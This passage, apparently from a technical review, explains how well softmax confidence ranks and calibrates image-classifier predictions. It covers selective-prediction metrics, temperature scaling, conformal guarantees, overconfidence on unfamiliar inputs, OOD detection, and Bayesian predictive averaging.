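A network that makes fewer errors tends to have a lower AURC, even if its confidence is uninformative. Excess AURC corrects for this by subtracting the AURC of a perfect ranking of the same answers. In the example, the perfect ranking has an AURC of 0.065, which leaves an excess of 0.136.

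Suppose a second network gets nine of ten answers right, but its one error has the second-highest confidence. Its AURC is 0.193, slightly better than the first network's 0.201, but its excess AURC of 0.183 is clearly worse.

The correction is incomplete. If the second network's error drops to third place, its excess AURC falls to 0.133, slightly better than the first network's. But the error still outranks seven of the nine right answers, and the AUROC is only 0.22, compared with 0.67 for the first network. Galil and colleagues also found that excess AURC remains sensitive to accuracy. To compare networks, they prefer AUROC or the largest coverage at which a network reaches a required accuracy. On ImageNet, for example, EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large convolutional network, had higher accuracy and a better AURC than a small vision transformer, but it did not reach 95% accuracy at any coverage.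 The transformer exceeded 95% at every coverage below 50%.

A perfect ranking is also an unrealistic standard for many datasets. If 70% of a group of identical blurred photographs show cats and 30% show dogs, a network that answers "cat" every time will be wrong on the dogs, and no score computed from the pixels can rank those errors last. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, therefore separate ranking error from the other reasons that a classifier falls short of the ideal curve. Write $\eta(x)$ for the probability that the network's answer to image $x$ is right. At coverage $c$, let $A_c$ be the images that the classifier accepts, and let $A_c^*$ be the same number of images with the highest values of $\eta$. The ranking error is

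$$\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}(c) = E[\eta(X) \mid X \in A_c^*] - E[\eta(X) \mid X \in A_c].$$

This is the accuracy that the classifier loses by accepting the wrong images. It is zero for the blurred photographs because every image has the same $\eta$ of 0.7, so no way of choosing which images to accept is better than choosing at random. Other sources of the shortfall include ambiguous labels, a network too simple for the task, the randomness of a finite test set and distribution shift.

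### Which networks and scores rank answers well

Galil and colleagues measured how well softmax confidence ranked the answers of 523 trained ImageNet classifiers from two public code libraries. To isolate the effect of a training method, they compared pairs of networks that had the same architecture and differed only in that method. Knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a trained teacher network, helped most. It improved AUROC in almost every pair, and its median gain was larger than that of pretraining on more data, adversarial training or learning from partly labelled data. Student networks often had a better AUROC than their teachers, but the researchers could not explain why.

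Some vision transformers outperformed all the other networks. One was right 99% of the time on the 47% of ImageNet images where it was most confident. Vision transformers trained in other ways did not stand out, so attention alone does not explain the advantage. The amount of training data does not explain it either.

The study also tested whether better calibrated networks rank their answers better. Over all the networks, a higher AUROC tended to accompany a lower ECE, with a rank correlation of −0.44. The correlation was −0.74 among 33 ResNets but +0.76 among 28 networks from a transformer family called XCiT, so the best calibrated XCiTs tended to rank their answers relatively badly.

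Jaeger and colleagues compared confidence scores for failure detection. According to Rabanser and Papernot, they found that softmax confidence is often hard to outperform despite its simplicity.

Shin and Kim (2026) reached a broadly similar conclusion in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*. They used damaged and unusual versions of ImageNet to test 18 existing alternatives to softmax confidence that need no retraining. On a vision transformer, softmax confidence had an average AUROC of 0.854, and all 18 alternatives scored lower. Some alternatives did better on particular networks. For example, fDBD, which uses the distance to the boundaries between classes, reached 0.801 on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.792 for softmax confidence. But on the ImageNet networks, fDBD was worse than softmax confidence in most conditions, by as much as 0.066. The most competitive alternative overall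 combines softmax confidence with a measure of unusual features, and its AUROC matched or beat that of softmax confidence alone in only 215 of 385 conditions.

### Temperature can change the ranking

Temperature scaling never changes the predicted class, but it can change which of two images has the higher confidence. Take these probabilities for two images, where the zero stands for a value too small to matter:

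| | Probabilities at $T = 1$ | Confidence at $T = 1$ | Confidence at $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.692, 0.308, 0 | 0.692 | 0.600 |
| Image B | 0.792, 0.104, 0.104 | 0.792 | 0.580 |

Setting the temperature to 2 is equivalent to taking the square root of each probability and dividing by the sum of the square roots. For image A, the square roots are 0.832 and 0.555, so the confidence is 0.832 / 1.387 = 0.600. For image B, they are 0.890, 0.322 and 0.322, so the confidence is 0.890 / 1.535 = 0.580.

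The images swap because B has two rival classes and A has only one. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by the exponential of the largest logit, $z_1$, gives

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{k \neq 1} \exp\left(-(z_1 - z_k)/T\right)}.$$

A higher temperature shrinks every gap between the top logit and the others, so each of the other classes adds more to the sum over the other classes. Image B has a larger gap below its top logit, but the terms for two other classes grow together. The two images have equal confidence at a temperature of about 1.76. With only two classes, the sum has one term, so the image with the larger gap has higher confidence at every temperature.

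Temperature scaling can improve or worsen how well confidence ranks predictions, depending on the network. Galil and colleagues found that it improved AUROC for most of their 523 classifiers, but the gains were mainly in networks with a fitted temperature below 1. AUROC tended to fall in networks with a temperature above 1. Overconfident networks need a temperature above 1, so correcting their probabilities may slightly worsen their ranking. An engineer can avoid this trade-off by ranking images with the original confidence and reporting the corrected confidence as a probability.

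Later results suggest that temperature scaling usually has little effect on ranking. Rabanser and Papernot applied it to three convolutional networks on CIFAR-100, and it lowered the ECE of all three but left their excess AURC largely unchanged. They also cite a 2024 study by Le-Coz and colleagues in which two other corrections, histogram binning and vector scaling, consistently lowered AUROC. Histogram binning discards the order of the images within each bin. Vector scaling was among the better corrections by Brier score in CalArena, so a correction that works well for reading confidence as a probability may be a poor choice for ranking.

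Larger improvements in ranking require information that the final probabilities don't contain. In the same CIFAR-100 experiment, averaging five independently trained networks reduced excess AURC the most. In *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, Rabanser (2025) proposes using the predictions of copies of one network saved at different points during training, which takes less computation than training several networks.

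### What softmax confidence leaves out

Shin and Kim describe how softmax confidence loses information by compressing hundreds of features into a single number. They look for the missing information in the network's last layer of features.

Suppose a network that classifies photographs as cats or dogs has two features, $a$ and $b$, and its logits are $a$ for cat and $-a$ for dog. Its confidence depends only on $a$. Among the cats it classified correctly in training, $b$ was always between −1 and 1. A new photograph with $b = 6$ is unlike any of them, which is a reason to doubt the network's answer, but the network's confidence is the same as for an ordinary cat with the same $a$.

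Real networks use far more features, and their logits may depend on all of them, so the argument has to be local. Let $\phi$ be the list of $D$ features for an image, and let $s(\phi)$ be its softmax confidence. A small change $v$ in the features changes the confidence by approximately

$$s(\phi + v) - s(\phi) \approx \nabla s(\phi) \cdot v.$$

If a small change $v$ in the features is perpendicular to the gradient $\nabla s(\phi)$, their dot product is zero and the confidence stays almost the same. The vision transformer in the study has 768 features, so there are 767 independent directions for such changes.

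This argument is limited because any smooth score that produces a single number has a single gradient, so it is also insensitive to all but one direction at each point. This insensitivity matters only if the other directions help to identify errors, and Shin and Kim acknowledge that only experiments can show whether they do.

Their method, CANARY, measures how unusual the features are for the predicted class and combines the result with softmax confidence:

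1. It collects the features of the training images that the network classified correctly, finds the 512 directions in which they vary most (fewer for networks with few features), and removes those directions. What remains is called the residual.
2. For a new image, it measures the distance from the image's residual to the 100th nearest residual among training images of the predicted class.
3. It converts the distance and the softmax confidence into percentiles, using correctly classified validation images as the reference. A high percentile $s_r$ means a typical residual, and a high percentile $s_m$ means high confidence.
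4. It ranks images by $w \ln s_m + (1-w) \ln s_r$, with the weight $w$ chosen on undamaged validation images.

With $w = 0.8$, an image at the 50th percentile for confidence but only the 2nd for its residual has a score of −1.34. An image at the 30th percentile for confidence and the 50th for its residual has a score of −1.10, so it ranks above the first image despite its lower confidence.

CANARY removes the main directions of variation because they mostly separate the classes, which softmax confidence already reflects. Comparing each residual with its predicted class, rather than with all classes, raised the residual score's AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when the score was used alone. When the score was combined with softmax confidence, the gain shrank to about 0.2 points on average, although it remained important for some unusual photographs.

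Shin and Kim tested three convolutional networks (ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-B and EfficientNet-B4) and two transformers (ViT-B/16 and Swin-B). They tested each network under 77 conditions, which gave 385 combinations of network and condition. In 75 of the conditions, the images were ImageNet photographs with one of 15 kinds of damage at one of five levels of severity. The other two conditions used ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that are difficult for classifiers, and ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions.

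| Network | Average AUROC, softmax confidence | Average AUROC, CANARY | Gain on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 | 0.0017 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.8389 | 0.8401 | 0.0062 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.8531 | 0.8576 | 0.0146 |
| Swin-B | 0.8298 | 0.8377 | 0.0191 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 | 0.0280 |

CANARY matched or beat softmax confidence in 382 of the 385 conditions by excess AURC and in 379 by AUROC, and its largest loss in AUROC was 0.0002. Its average gain was below 0.01 on every network. Gains were larger on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R than on damaged photographs, and larger for networks whose softmax confidence ranked answers poorly. For example, two versions of ViT-B/16 differed only in their final training, and the one with the weaker softmax ranking gained 0.0042 while the other gained 0.0008.

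The count of 382 overstates the improvement, since a gain of 0.0001 counts as much as one of 0.03. The conditions are also not independent, because 375 of them use damaged versions of the same photographs. Shin and Kim were testing their own method, and other researchers' scores averaged higher than CANARY on CIFAR-100 and on a sixth, self-supervised network. CANARY cannot detect an error when the image's features are typical of the wrong class. On ImageNet-A, it raised ResNet-50's AUROC only from 0.554 to 0.556, and both values are close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

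### What a formal guarantee can cover

A user can get a guarantee from softmax confidence without assuming it is calibrated. This requires a calibration set, meaning labelled images the network did not train on.

A user can bound the selective risk, which is the error rate on images above a confidence threshold, by testing the network on calibration images. Suppose the user fixes the threshold in advance, 300 calibration images exceed it, and the network is right on all 300. If the selective risk were 1%, this would happen only $0.99^{300}$, or 4.9%, of the time, so the user can conclude with 95% confidence that the selective risk is below 1%. If the user instead tries 100 thresholds and picks the best, one of them may look good by luck. A simple correction divides the permitted 5% chance of failure by 100, which raises the bound for 300 right answers from 1% to 2.5%.

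Conformal prediction gives a different guarantee. It returns a set of labels for each image, and the set contains the correct label with a probability that the user chooses, such as 90%. A simple version takes each of $n$ calibration images and computes the score $1 - p_y$, where $p_y$ is the softmax probability of the correct class. To obtain a probability of at least $1 - \alpha$, the user sorts the scores from lowest to highest and finds the one at position

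$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. This score becomes the cutoff $q$. The set for a new image contains every class $k$ with $1 - p_k \leq q$.

With 99 calibration images and a target of 90%, the cutoff is the 90th lowest score. If that score is 0.85, each set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.15. Probabilities of 0.84 for cat, 0.11 for dog and 0.05 for fox give the set {cat}, while 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 give {cat, dog}.

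The guarantee follows from a counting argument. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions among the combined scores. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and when it is, the set contains the correct label. The argument holds for any network, but a poor one produces larger sets. *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports set sizes for a ResNet-56 on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. With a common conformal method, sets had to contain 3.2 labels on average to include the correct one 90% of the time, 6.9 for 95% and 25.8 for 99%.

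The 90% rate at which the sets contain the correct label is an average over images. If 80% of images are easy and their sets always contain the correct label, the sets for the other 20% can miss it half the time and the overall rate will still be 90%. Softmax confidence does not always identify the difficult images. Akhavan Attar and colleagues show two CIFAR-100 images to which the ResNet-56 gave confidences of 1.0 and 0.998. The network classified the first correctly but ranked the correct class 27th for the second.

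The logits of these two images differed much more than their probabilities did. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged, so the probabilities don't depend on the overall level of the logits. The negative free energy, $\log \sum_k \exp(z_k)$, rises with that level and was 32.5 for the first image and 14.1 for the second. Akhavan Attar and colleagues use it to adjust the conformal scores so that unfamiliar images tend to get larger sets. In their own test, this reduced the average set size at 99% from 25.8 labels to 22.9. The negative free energy does badly as a replacement for softmax confidence. In Shin and Kim's comparison, its average AUROC on the vision transformer was 0.774, against 0.854 for softmax confidence.

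The conformal guarantee requires the calibration and test images to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Random draws from one collection are exchangeable. The bound on selective risk requires slightly more, that the images are independent draws from the same distribution. A new camera or a different mix of patients can violate both assumptions, and the stated 90% or 1% then no longer applies. Rabanser and Papernot found that selective accuracy fell further below the ideal curve as they increased the damage to CIFAR-10 images. The ranking by confidence was also further from ideal when they tested a cancer detector on tissue images from a hospital that had supplied none of its training data. A clinic adopting such a detector would need to label some of its own images and recompute the threshold before relying on either guarantee.

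## Why can a network be confident about inputs unlike its training data?

A softmax has to divide all the probability among the known classes, even when none of them is correct. If a cat-and-dog classifier receives a photograph of an aeroplane, the split depends on where the image's features lie relative to the decision boundary, which is the set of points where the two logits are equal. Let $\phi$ again be the image's list of features, and let $w_{\text{cat}}$ and $w_{\text{dog}}$ be the last layer's weights for the two classes. Leaving aside constant offsets, the gap between the logits is

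$$z_{\text{cat}} - z_{\text{dog}} = (w_{\text{cat}} - w_{\text{dog}}) \cdot \phi = \|w_{\text{cat}} - w_{\text{dog}}\| \, d,$$

where $d$ is the distance of the features from the boundary, counted as positive on the cat side. Suppose $\|w_{\text{cat}} - w_{\text{dog}}\|$ is 2 and the training cats lie about 2 units from the boundary. Their logit gap is 4, which gives a confidence of 0.982. If an aeroplane's features lie 5 units out on the same side, the gap is 10 and the confidence is 0.99995. The network is then more confident about the aeroplane than about a typical cat, although no training image had features like these. Another aeroplane might have features far from all the training images but right on the boundary, and its confidence would be 0.5.

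### Why confidence approaches 1 far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that very high confidence is almost unavoidable for ReLU networks on inputs far enough from the training data. These networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

A convolutional network with ReLU activations is piecewise linear. Convolutions, fully connected layers, shortcuts and average pooling all compute weighted sums, while ReLU and max pooling switch between a few linear functions. The network therefore divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region, every logit is a fixed weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant.

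Now take an input $x$ and multiply all its pixel values by a factor $\alpha$. As $\alpha$ grows, the input moves along a straight ray away from the origin (an image in which every value is zero). The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves a region cannot enter it again. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually stay in one of them for good. There, the logit of class $k$ is

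$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha \, (v_k \cdot x) + a_k,$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are that region's weights and constant for the class. Let $m$ be the class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$. Its lead over any other class is

$$f_m(\alpha x) - f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha \, (v_m - v_k) \cdot x + (a_m - a_k).$$

The constants stop mattering as $\alpha$ grows, and the lead over every other class increases in proportion to $\alpha$. The softmax confidence therefore tends to 1. For example, if there are two classes and the gap is $0.5\alpha$:

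| Factor $\alpha$ | Logit gap | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.993 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.99995 |

Temperature scaling only postpones this. With a temperature of 2, the confidence reaches 0.993 at a factor of 20 instead of 10.

The theorem applies only to networks whose activation functions are ReLU or leaky ReLU, a variant that shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. This excludes ConvNeXt, which uses a smooth function. The theorem also requires that no two classes have identical weights $v_k$ within a region, though Hein and colleagues think this would hardly ever happen in a normally trained network. The result can also fail for inputs where two classes tie for the largest $v_k \cdot x$, but these are a vanishingly small share of all inputs.

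The theorem's most important condition is that $\alpha$ can grow without limit. Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to images. To test whether scaling matters in practice, Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until each network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a LeNet trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. When they forced the pixel values back into the valid range, the networks' confidence was still above 95% on at least 98.7% of the images for each of the four training datasets.

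The softmax function does not cause this overconfidence, because radial basis function networks use the same softmax and their confidence falls toward chance far from the training data. Hein and colleagues also analysed these networks, in which each logit is a sum of contributions from individual training points, and each contribution shrinks rapidly with distance. Suppose such a network has two classes and the logit gap is at most $10\exp(-r^2)$ at distance $r$ from the nearest training point. Its confidence is then at most about 0.975 at a distance of 1 and about 0.5003 at a distance of 3. Kristiadi and colleagues later proved that a Bayesian treatment of a ReLU network's weights can also keep confidence below 1 far from the training data.

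Training on noise helps with some unfamiliar images. Hein and colleagues filled half of each training batch with noise images and penalised the network for its highest confidence in a small neighbourhood of each one. The table gives the average confidence of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, where an even split over the ten classes would be 0.100:

| Test images | Ordinary training | Training with noise |
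|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.112 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.800 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.764 |

The training did not reduce accuracy, and it greatly reduced confidence on house numbers, which the network had never trained on. But it did not reduce confidence on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like those in CIFAR-10. The third row also shows how easy it is to find meaningless images that an ordinary network classifies with near certainty. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had already built such images in 2015.

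### Why softmax confidence still detects many unfamiliar images

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, argue that tests on scaled-up inputs are misleading about ordinary photographs. Multiplying the pixel values of a handwritten digit produces a brighter digit, which is arguably still familiar. When the unfamiliar images come from another image dataset, softmax confidence separates them from familiar ones with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.99. Methods designed to measure uncertainty typically raise the AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.05.

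Pearce and colleagues partly explain why unfamiliar images can receive low confidence by the way training arranges the decision boundaries. Each logit equals $\|w_k\| \|\phi\| \cos\theta_k$, where $\theta_k$ is the angle between the image's features $\phi$ and the weights $w_k$ for class $k$. They proved, under idealised assumptions, that a regularised cross-entropy loss is lowest when the weight vectors have equal lengths and point as far away from one another as possible, which for three classes means angles of 120 degrees. The weights of real trained networks came close to this arrangement, although related classes such as dog breeds had somewhat similar weights. An even arrangement leaves more room near the boundaries for unfamiliar images to receive low confidence.

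To test whether the arrangement matters, the researchers froze the last-layer weights of a small LeNet in various positions and trained the other layers to recognise three handwritten digits. They then used pictures of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST dataset as unfamiliar images. Every version was about 99.5% accurate on digits, but the AUROC was high only when the frozen weights were evenly spaced or when the network learned its own weights. This is good evidence that the arrangement helps to cause the low confidence, at least in a small network with three classes.

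Convolutional filters also respond weakly to unfamiliar images. A shirt contains few of the strokes that distinguish one digit from another, so its feature vector $\phi$ tends to have a smaller norm than a digit's. The strokes it does contain rarely occur in a familiar combination, so $\phi$ also tends not to align with any class's weights.

Pearce and colleagues summarise both effects in an approximate formula for $K$ evenly arranged classes. Let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between $\phi$ and the nearest weight vector. With weight vectors of length 1,

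$$\text{confidence} \approx \frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\exp\left(-\|\phi\|\left(c + \frac{1}{K-1}\right)\right)}.$$

With ten classes, a familiar image with $\|\phi\| = 10$ and $c = 0.9$ has a confidence of 0.9996. Halving the length of $\phi$ lowers the confidence to 0.946, exactly as a temperature of 2 would. If $c$ also falls to 0.5, the confidence is 0.70. Scaling up the pixels makes $\phi$ longer, which raises the confidence.

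They also tested this filtering on random images by training a convolutional network on digits reduced to 9 by 9 black or white pixels and giving it more than 100 million random patterns. The examples classified most confidently as each digit were noisy, but all had features that resembled that digit. However, random patterns are a much easier test than photographs of similar objects.

### When features overlap

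Softmax confidence can fail on an unfamiliar image for two reasons. The image's features may lie beyond those of the training images on the confident side of a boundary, as in the aeroplane example. Pearce and colleagues call this extrapolation. Or the image's features may coincide with those of a familiar class, so no score computed from them can distinguish the image from members of that class.

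To estimate how much extrapolation and overlap each matter, the researchers trained a ResNet-18 on each of five datasets and used the other four as unfamiliar images. They first scored the images by softmax entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when the probability is evenly spread. They then scored each image by the estimated density of training features around its own features. This density score can detect extrapolation, because few training images have features in those regions, but it cannot detect overlap. The increase in AUROC from entropy to density therefore estimates the loss from extrapolation, and the gap between the density score's AUROC and 1 estimates the loss from overlap.

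| Training data | AUROC lost to extrapolation | AUROC lost to feature overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.032 | 0.005 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.097 | 0.015 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.023 | 0.068 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.036 | 0.107 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.020 | 0.175 |
| Average | 0.042 | 0.074 |

Overlap was a larger problem than extrapolation on average, which Pearce and colleagues believe goes against common intuition in the field. However, extrapolation was the larger problem for the two simple greyscale datasets, while overlap was larger for the three colour ones. The overlap figures may be too high, because they include any errors in the density estimate.

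*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a ResNet-18 trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks that classified 95% of test images correctly. When it was given photographs of dogs, their features almost completely overlapped with those of cats, because training had never required the network to distinguish them. A score based on the distance between features separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of only 0.537.

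Pretraining on a varied dataset can reduce the overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs by giving the network more features. Pearce and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained convolutional network on five small datasets, including pets, flowers and satellite images. Softmax entropy separated familiar from unfamiliar images with an average AUROC of 0.995, and the density score was almost perfect. However, the unfamiliar images were very different from the training data. A network trained on pets, for example, had to reject satellite images. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) tested the harder case of new classes from the same domain. A distance score based on a teacher network's features, with a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, wrongly accepted about 1% of images from other domains but 81% of those from held-out classes in the same domain.

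### Ambiguous or unfamiliar?

A second problem is that even when an unfamiliar image receives low confidence, the softmax output doesn't distinguish it from an ambiguous image of a familiar kind. An output of 0.5 for "4" and 0.5 for "9" might come from a sloppy digit that people would also disagree about or from a picture of a shoe, and the softmax entropy is the same in both cases.

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, demonstrated this with Dirty-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with many ambiguous ones added. Softmax entropy separated the clear digits from the ambiguous ones well. But its values for pictures of clothing ranged from low to high, so no threshold could separate clothing from digits. Ordinary benchmarks tend to hide the problem because they contain few ambiguous images.

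The entropy of an unfamiliar image can also depend on the accident of which network someone trained. Suppose three networks, identical except for their random starting weights, give these probabilities for "4" when the only alternative is "9":

| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous digit | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Shoe | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

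The average prediction has an entropy of 0.69 for both images. But the individual entropies for the shoe are 0.06, 0.69 and 0.06, so someone who had trained only network 1 or 3 would conclude that the shoe's class was much more certain than the digit's. Mukhoti and colleagues prove more generally that if the averaged predictions for two images have the same entropy, but the networks disagree more about one of them, then at least one network has lower entropy on that image than on the other.

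Their alternative, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), uses a single network but measures the two kinds of doubt separately:

1. It trains a ResNet with spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch the distances between inputs.
2. After training, it computes the mean and covariance of the features for each class and fits a Gaussian distribution to each.
3. For a new image, it computes the density of the features by adding up the Gaussians, weighted by how common each class is. A low density means that the image is unfamiliar and the prediction is untrustworthy.
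4. If the density is high, the softmax entropy indicates whether the image is ambiguous.

The restriction in the first step is there to prevent overlap. The aim is to keep distances between features roughly in proportion to distances between inputs:

$$K_L \, d(x_1, x_2) \;\leq\; d(\phi_1, \phi_2) \;\leq\; K_U \, d(x_1, x_2).$$

The lower bound keeps different inputs from collapsing onto the same features, and the upper bound keeps small changes to the input from changing the features too much. The ResNet's shortcuts help maintain the lower bound by carrying each layer's input forward. When Mukhoti and colleagues fitted densities to the features of a LeNet and a VGG-16, which have no shortcuts, the densities for clothing and digits overlapped.

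The following AUROCs are for a wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Tiny-ImageNet contains small versions of ImageNet photographs, and ImageNet-O contains difficult photographs of classes outside ImageNet.

| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Softmax entropy | DDU density |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.944 | 0.979 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.894 | 0.913 |
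| CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.884 | 0.911 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.815 | 0.831 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-O | 0.507 | 0.594 |

Density was better in every row, but the gains on CIFAR were modest and neither score worked well on ImageNet-O.

The separation helped much more when the researchers used the scores to choose which images to label. Starting from 20 labelled digits, they repeatedly labelled the five most uncertain images in a pool that held 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. With DDU's density, the network reached 70% accuracy after 240 labels. With softmax entropy, which is high for ambiguous digits, accuracy never rose much above 50%.

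Softmax confidence is still needed to find ordinary errors, because ambiguous digits have much the same density as clear ones. The software library described in *probly* (2026) therefore uses softmax entropy to determine when DDU abstains.

### What does OOD detection measure?

Many researchers use out-of-distribution (OOD) detection to test estimates of epistemic uncertainty, reasoning that a model should be most uncertain about the kinds of images it never trained on. Li and colleagues object that a classifier's uncertainty is about which of the known labels is right, while OOD detection is about whether the image comes from a different source.

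A network can be unsure about images like its training data and confident about images unlike it. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so the correct label is uncertain even though the photographs are familiar. Li and colleagues found that scores based on the logits distinguished these photographs from images outside ImageNet's classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The networks were also as confident about pictures of striped textures as about ordinary ImageNet photographs. Across 14 models and several datasets, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

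Li and colleagues extend the objection to Bayesian methods. With unlimited photographs of cats and dogs, no epistemic uncertainty would remain about the best weights for telling them apart, so it couldn't be used to detect that an aeroplane is neither. They fitted an approximate Bayesian last layer to classify aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, and it became worse at detecting out-of-distribution inputs as they added training data. With only three classes and one Bayesian layer, this small demonstration supports the argument but doesn't show how large the effect is in practice.

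Density estimates don't fully solve the problem either. The ideal score for detecting images from another source is the ratio $p_{\text{ood}}(x)/p_{\text{id}}(x)$, where $p_{\text{id}}$ is the density of familiar inputs and $p_{\text{ood}}$ is the density of unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues give an example with a single number as input. Familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The values −2 and 2 are equally rare among familiar inputs, so they get the same density score, but the ratio is 7.4 at 2 and 0.002 at −2. Engineers usually can't calculate this ratio because they don't know in advance what the unfamiliar inputs will look like.

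To estimate the best that any score based on a network's features could do, the researchers trained a linear classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar images. Even with features from a very large vision transformer, its AUROC fell more than 0.05 short of 1 on a difficult ImageNet test. A nonlinear classifier might separate some images that a linear one cannot, so the researchers go too far in calling this shortfall irreducible. Existing scores did considerably worse than the linear classifier, largely because they gave weight to features irrelevant to the particular unfamiliar images.

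Some poor results come from faults in the benchmarks. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found that one benchmark had included a class from the training data among its "unfamiliar" images. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper presents this as a complement to Li and colleagues' argument, since this kind of fault can be removed.

Researchers have responded to the objection in different ways. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026), which studies uncertainty caused by disagreement among annotators, rejects out-of-distribution (OOD) detection as a test for its purposes. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) still uses OOD detection and does not claim to resolve the objection, but notes that its method explicitly compares each new input with the training data. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) used OOD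 detection as one of several tests and cautioned that the best score may depend on the type of shift.

*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It measures how well uncertainty estimates identify regret, the extra expected loss a network incurs compared with the best possible prediction. Suppose 70% of people label a blurred photograph "cat" and 30% label it "dog". With cross-entropy loss, a network that outputs 0.7 for cat has zero regret, even though the image is ambiguous, while a network that outputs 0.95 has a regret of 0.32.

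Measuring regret requires many human labels per image. The study used CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 for each CIFAR-10 test image, to rank 14 methods by regret, including ensembles and DDU. It then compared this ranking with the methods' ranking on OOD detection, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The correlation was 0.18 when the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100 and 0.04 when they came from more distant datasets. Random variation in training doesn't explain these low correlations, because the regret rankings from two training runs had a correlation of 0.93.

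The disagreement was smaller in some other settings. The correlations were 0.64 and 0.47 on a dataset of faces labelled by apparent age, and they rose to between 0.22 and 0.53 on CIFAR-10H with other loss functions. Selective prediction was a much better substitute for regret on CIFAR-10H, with a correlation of 0.96, but the correlation was 0.25 on one dataset of tree images when the networks were trained on the full distribution of human labels.

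Paplhám and colleagues conclude that researchers should state which decision an uncertainty estimate is meant to support. Regret cannot replace out-of-distribution detection in every case, because it is defined only when the possible labels include a sensible answer. If a classifier for apes and bears may receive photographs of house numbers, an engineer still needs to test whether it can reject them, using images like those it will receive in practice.

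## How do Bayesian networks compute predictive uncertainty?

Like an ordinary network, a Bayesian neural network usually ends in a softmax layer. But it computes softmax probabilities for many settings of its weights and averages them, giving more influence to the settings that fit the training data well.

### Averaging over the posterior

Let $\theta$ stand for all of a network's weights and $\mathcal{D}$ for the training images and their labels. The prior $p(\theta)$ expresses how plausible each setting of the weights is before training, and it usually favours small weights. The likelihood $p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)$ is the probability that a network with weights $\theta$ gives to all the recorded labels together. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

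$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)}{\int p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta')\, p(\theta')\, d\theta'}.$$

For a new image $x$, the probability of class $k$ is the posterior predictive

$$p(y = k \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y = k \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})\, d\theta.$$

Here $p(y = k \mid x, \theta)$ is the ordinary softmax probability of class $k$ from a network with weights $\theta$. The integral averages this probability over all possible $\theta$, weighted by the posterior.

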